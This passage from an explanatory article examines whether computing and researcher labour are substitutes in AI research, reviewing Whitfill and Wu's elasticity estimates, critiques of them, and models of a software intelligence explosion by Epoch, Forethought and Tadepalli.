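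Davidson accepted the historical point against the simple version of the formula, but found it weaker if "experiments" means runs close to the size of the largest. The number of such runs has not grown by many orders of magnitude, and he guessed that it has fallen a little. He argued in his original note that software progress should then have slowed, which it didn't. But another reader pointed out that a company spending $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still spend half of it on 500 tests at 0.1% of full size. By this reasoning, individual laboratories may have run as many such tests as before.

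### Four laboratories, two answers

A growing ratio of computing to labour doesn't show that the two are substitutes, because computing has also become much cheaper. Measuring σ requires comparing the change in the ratio with the change in relative prices. Whitfill and Wu made this comparison for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

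They regressed the log of computing per employee on the log of the wage divided by the price of computing, so the coefficient is σ. This assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of employees and computing for the research they want to do. They also allowed for permanent differences between companies.

Their baseline estimate is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 when they allow for errors in the data. At that value, computing and labour are strong substitutes. In an alternative version, the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning research computing divided by the computing used to train the company's models that year. That version gives an estimate of −0.10, with corresponding standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. An elasticity can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution.

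The same data can give opposite answers depending on whether we count calculations or experiments. In an invented example, the price of a calculation falls to a hundredth of its old level relative to wages, and a laboratory responds by using 1,000 times as much computing per employee. Since 1,000 is 100 to the power of 1.5, σ is 1.5. Over the same period, a full-size training run comes to need 10,000 times as much computing. A near-frontier experiment is then 100 times more expensive relative to wages, and the laboratory runs a tenth as many per employee, so σ is 0.5. Both values are consistent with the same tenfold rise in spending on computing relative to wages, because the use of computing grew by a larger factor than its price fell, while the price of an experiment rose by a larger factor than the number of experiments fell.

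#### How far to trust the estimates

Whitfill and Wu don't know how much computing each company uses for research, so they assume it is always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In the frontier version, this assumption fixes the number of experiments, so experiments per employee change only when headcount does. They warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

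Critics also question the level of the figures. By this method, OpenAI's research computing would have cost about $30 million, but the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024. Such an error biases σ if the ratio of the true figure to the estimate changed as chips got cheaper, whereas a constant ratio drops out of the regression.

The elasticity is also hard to identify because wages, chip prices, headcount and training runs all moved strongly in one direction over the decade, so the 27 observations contain little independent variation. Whitfill and Wu used local wages as an instrument and got 2.77 and 0.13, close to their main results. But the headcounts include sales and operations staff, some wages come from job postings, and the value of employees' shares rose enormously. A company that can't hire good researchers quickly enough may also buy more chips than the formula implies.

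The baseline result is also less stable than the near-zero one. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49 (standard error 0.67), and calculating computing prices differently lowers it to 0.89 (standard error 0.10). Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which implies complements rather than substitutes. It also implies a ceiling of about 300 with equal weights, or about 30 if computing has a weight of two-thirds.

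Software progress also complicates the baseline. If better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips, experiments per employee rose faster, and the price of an experiment fell faster, than the data show. Adding the same percentage to both changes lowers an estimate that is above 1, moving it closer to 1. The evidence therefore doesn't rule out Davidson's range or Epoch's 0.7, but it does suggest that the answer depends on how large a useful experiment has to be.

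### Counting a laboratory's flexibility twice

Whitfill and Wu compare whole laboratories, so their estimate includes any movement of people from small tests to data work when a laboratory adjusts to new prices. They measured σ_agg for a laboratory instead of σ for one of its directions.

Adding a further gain from switching directions would count the switching twice. For example, if σ is 0.3 within each direction, χ is 0.25 and ε is 3, the laboratory's elasticity is 0.98. Someone who mistook 0.98 for the elasticity within a single direction and applied the formula again would get 1.48 and wrongly conclude that computing and thinking are substitutes.

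Davidson's strongest-link argument is therefore a good reason to raise an elasticity estimate that covers only one research direction or comes from an industry with fewer alternatives. It justifies raising an estimate for a whole laboratory only to account for movement the data couldn't include, such as movement between laboratories or into directions that hardly existed before 2025.

### Models with a fixed supply of chips

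There are several models of whether software progress could sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips. The simplest, in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, has thinking as its only input. In this model, progress accelerates if the returns to research, r, exceed 1, meaning that doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles software efficiency. For the chess program Stockfish, which has the best data, r is about 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15.

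This model has only one research direction, so effort can't move between directions. The chess estimate also measures effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes, which is closer to a measure of experiments than of thinking. It can't show what would happen if developers thought more but ran the same number of tests.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* likewise weighs the feedback from better AI researchers against the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Davidson, one of its authors, says it set ρ to 0. This assumption allows thinking to replace computing without limit but doesn't specify whether researchers do this by changing direction or by designing better experiments.

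With ρ at 0 and two-thirds of the weight on computing, doubling the amount of thinking raises research input by only 26%. Ho and Whitfill find that this cuts the effective returns to about a third, which puts them below 1.

Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for different values of σ. In their model, software quality A improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F^λ,

where F is the CES combination of research computing and thinking. The exponent φ captures how existing progress affects the search for more, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another. AI supplies the thinking, so the amount of thinking grows with A. An explosion then requires φ + λ > 1 if σ is above 1, and φ + (1 − α)λ > 1 if σ is exactly 1. If σ is below 1, it requires φ > 1. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have produced an explosion.

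That conclusion depends on the number of experiments staying fixed. If better software lets the same chips supply twice as much thinking and twice as many experiments, F doubles regardless of σ, and the condition becomes φ + λ > 1 again. Davidson makes this argument without the algebra. The argument holds as long as researchers can learn from models of a constant level of ability. If they have to test models near the frontier, and the frontier advances with the software, the efficiency gains cancel out and σ matters again.

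#### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli's paper, from October 2026, divides the thinking involved in research into tasks. It defines efficiency as how much work AI gets done per unit of computing on tasks it can do, and capability as the share of tasks it can do. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit overall progress, while improving capability alone leaves a fixed number of chips to cover more and more tasks.

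In the baseline, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of 2 needed to keep progress going. Capability is well above its threshold, with a return of 3.45 against a required 1. Both conditions hold in 49% of 200,000 simulations that vary the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli cautions that this share is not the probability of an explosion.

This model makes the clearest assumption about how effort moves. It assumes that the laboratory always assigns people and AI to the tasks where they add most to total output, so people leave the tasks that AI takes over. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, if AI could do 90% of tasks at unlimited speed, research could reach about 370 times its original pace. If the displaced people stayed idle, the limit would be about 37 times. But in the model every task is necessary and the tasks are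 complements, so the laboratory can't avoid a slow task by choosing another route to better AI.

Tadepalli deliberately leaves out the computing used for experiments and holds fixed only the chips that run AI researchers. The 49% is therefore about whether AI can replace human thinking. A shortage of experiments could still stop an acceleration that satisfies both conditions. In reality, a laboratory could move chips from running AI researchers to running experiments. If experiments used half of its chips at the start, this shift could at most double the ceiling.

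METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, summarises a broader set of models from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by nine economists including Whitfill and Wu. The paper discusses possible bottlenecks, including experiments, data and the computing used to train and run AI. Two of the economists write that there is no overwhelming evidence for any of these bottlenecks, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They want AI companies to release more data.

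Ho and Whitfill propose experiments, including one that would give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets. A version of this could separate the two kinds of flexibility that laboratory data mix together. Some teams would have to keep working on the same question with fewer chips and more AI assistance, while others could switch to any question that served the same goal. The first group's results would help estimate σ within a direction, and the difference between the groups would show how much switching adds.
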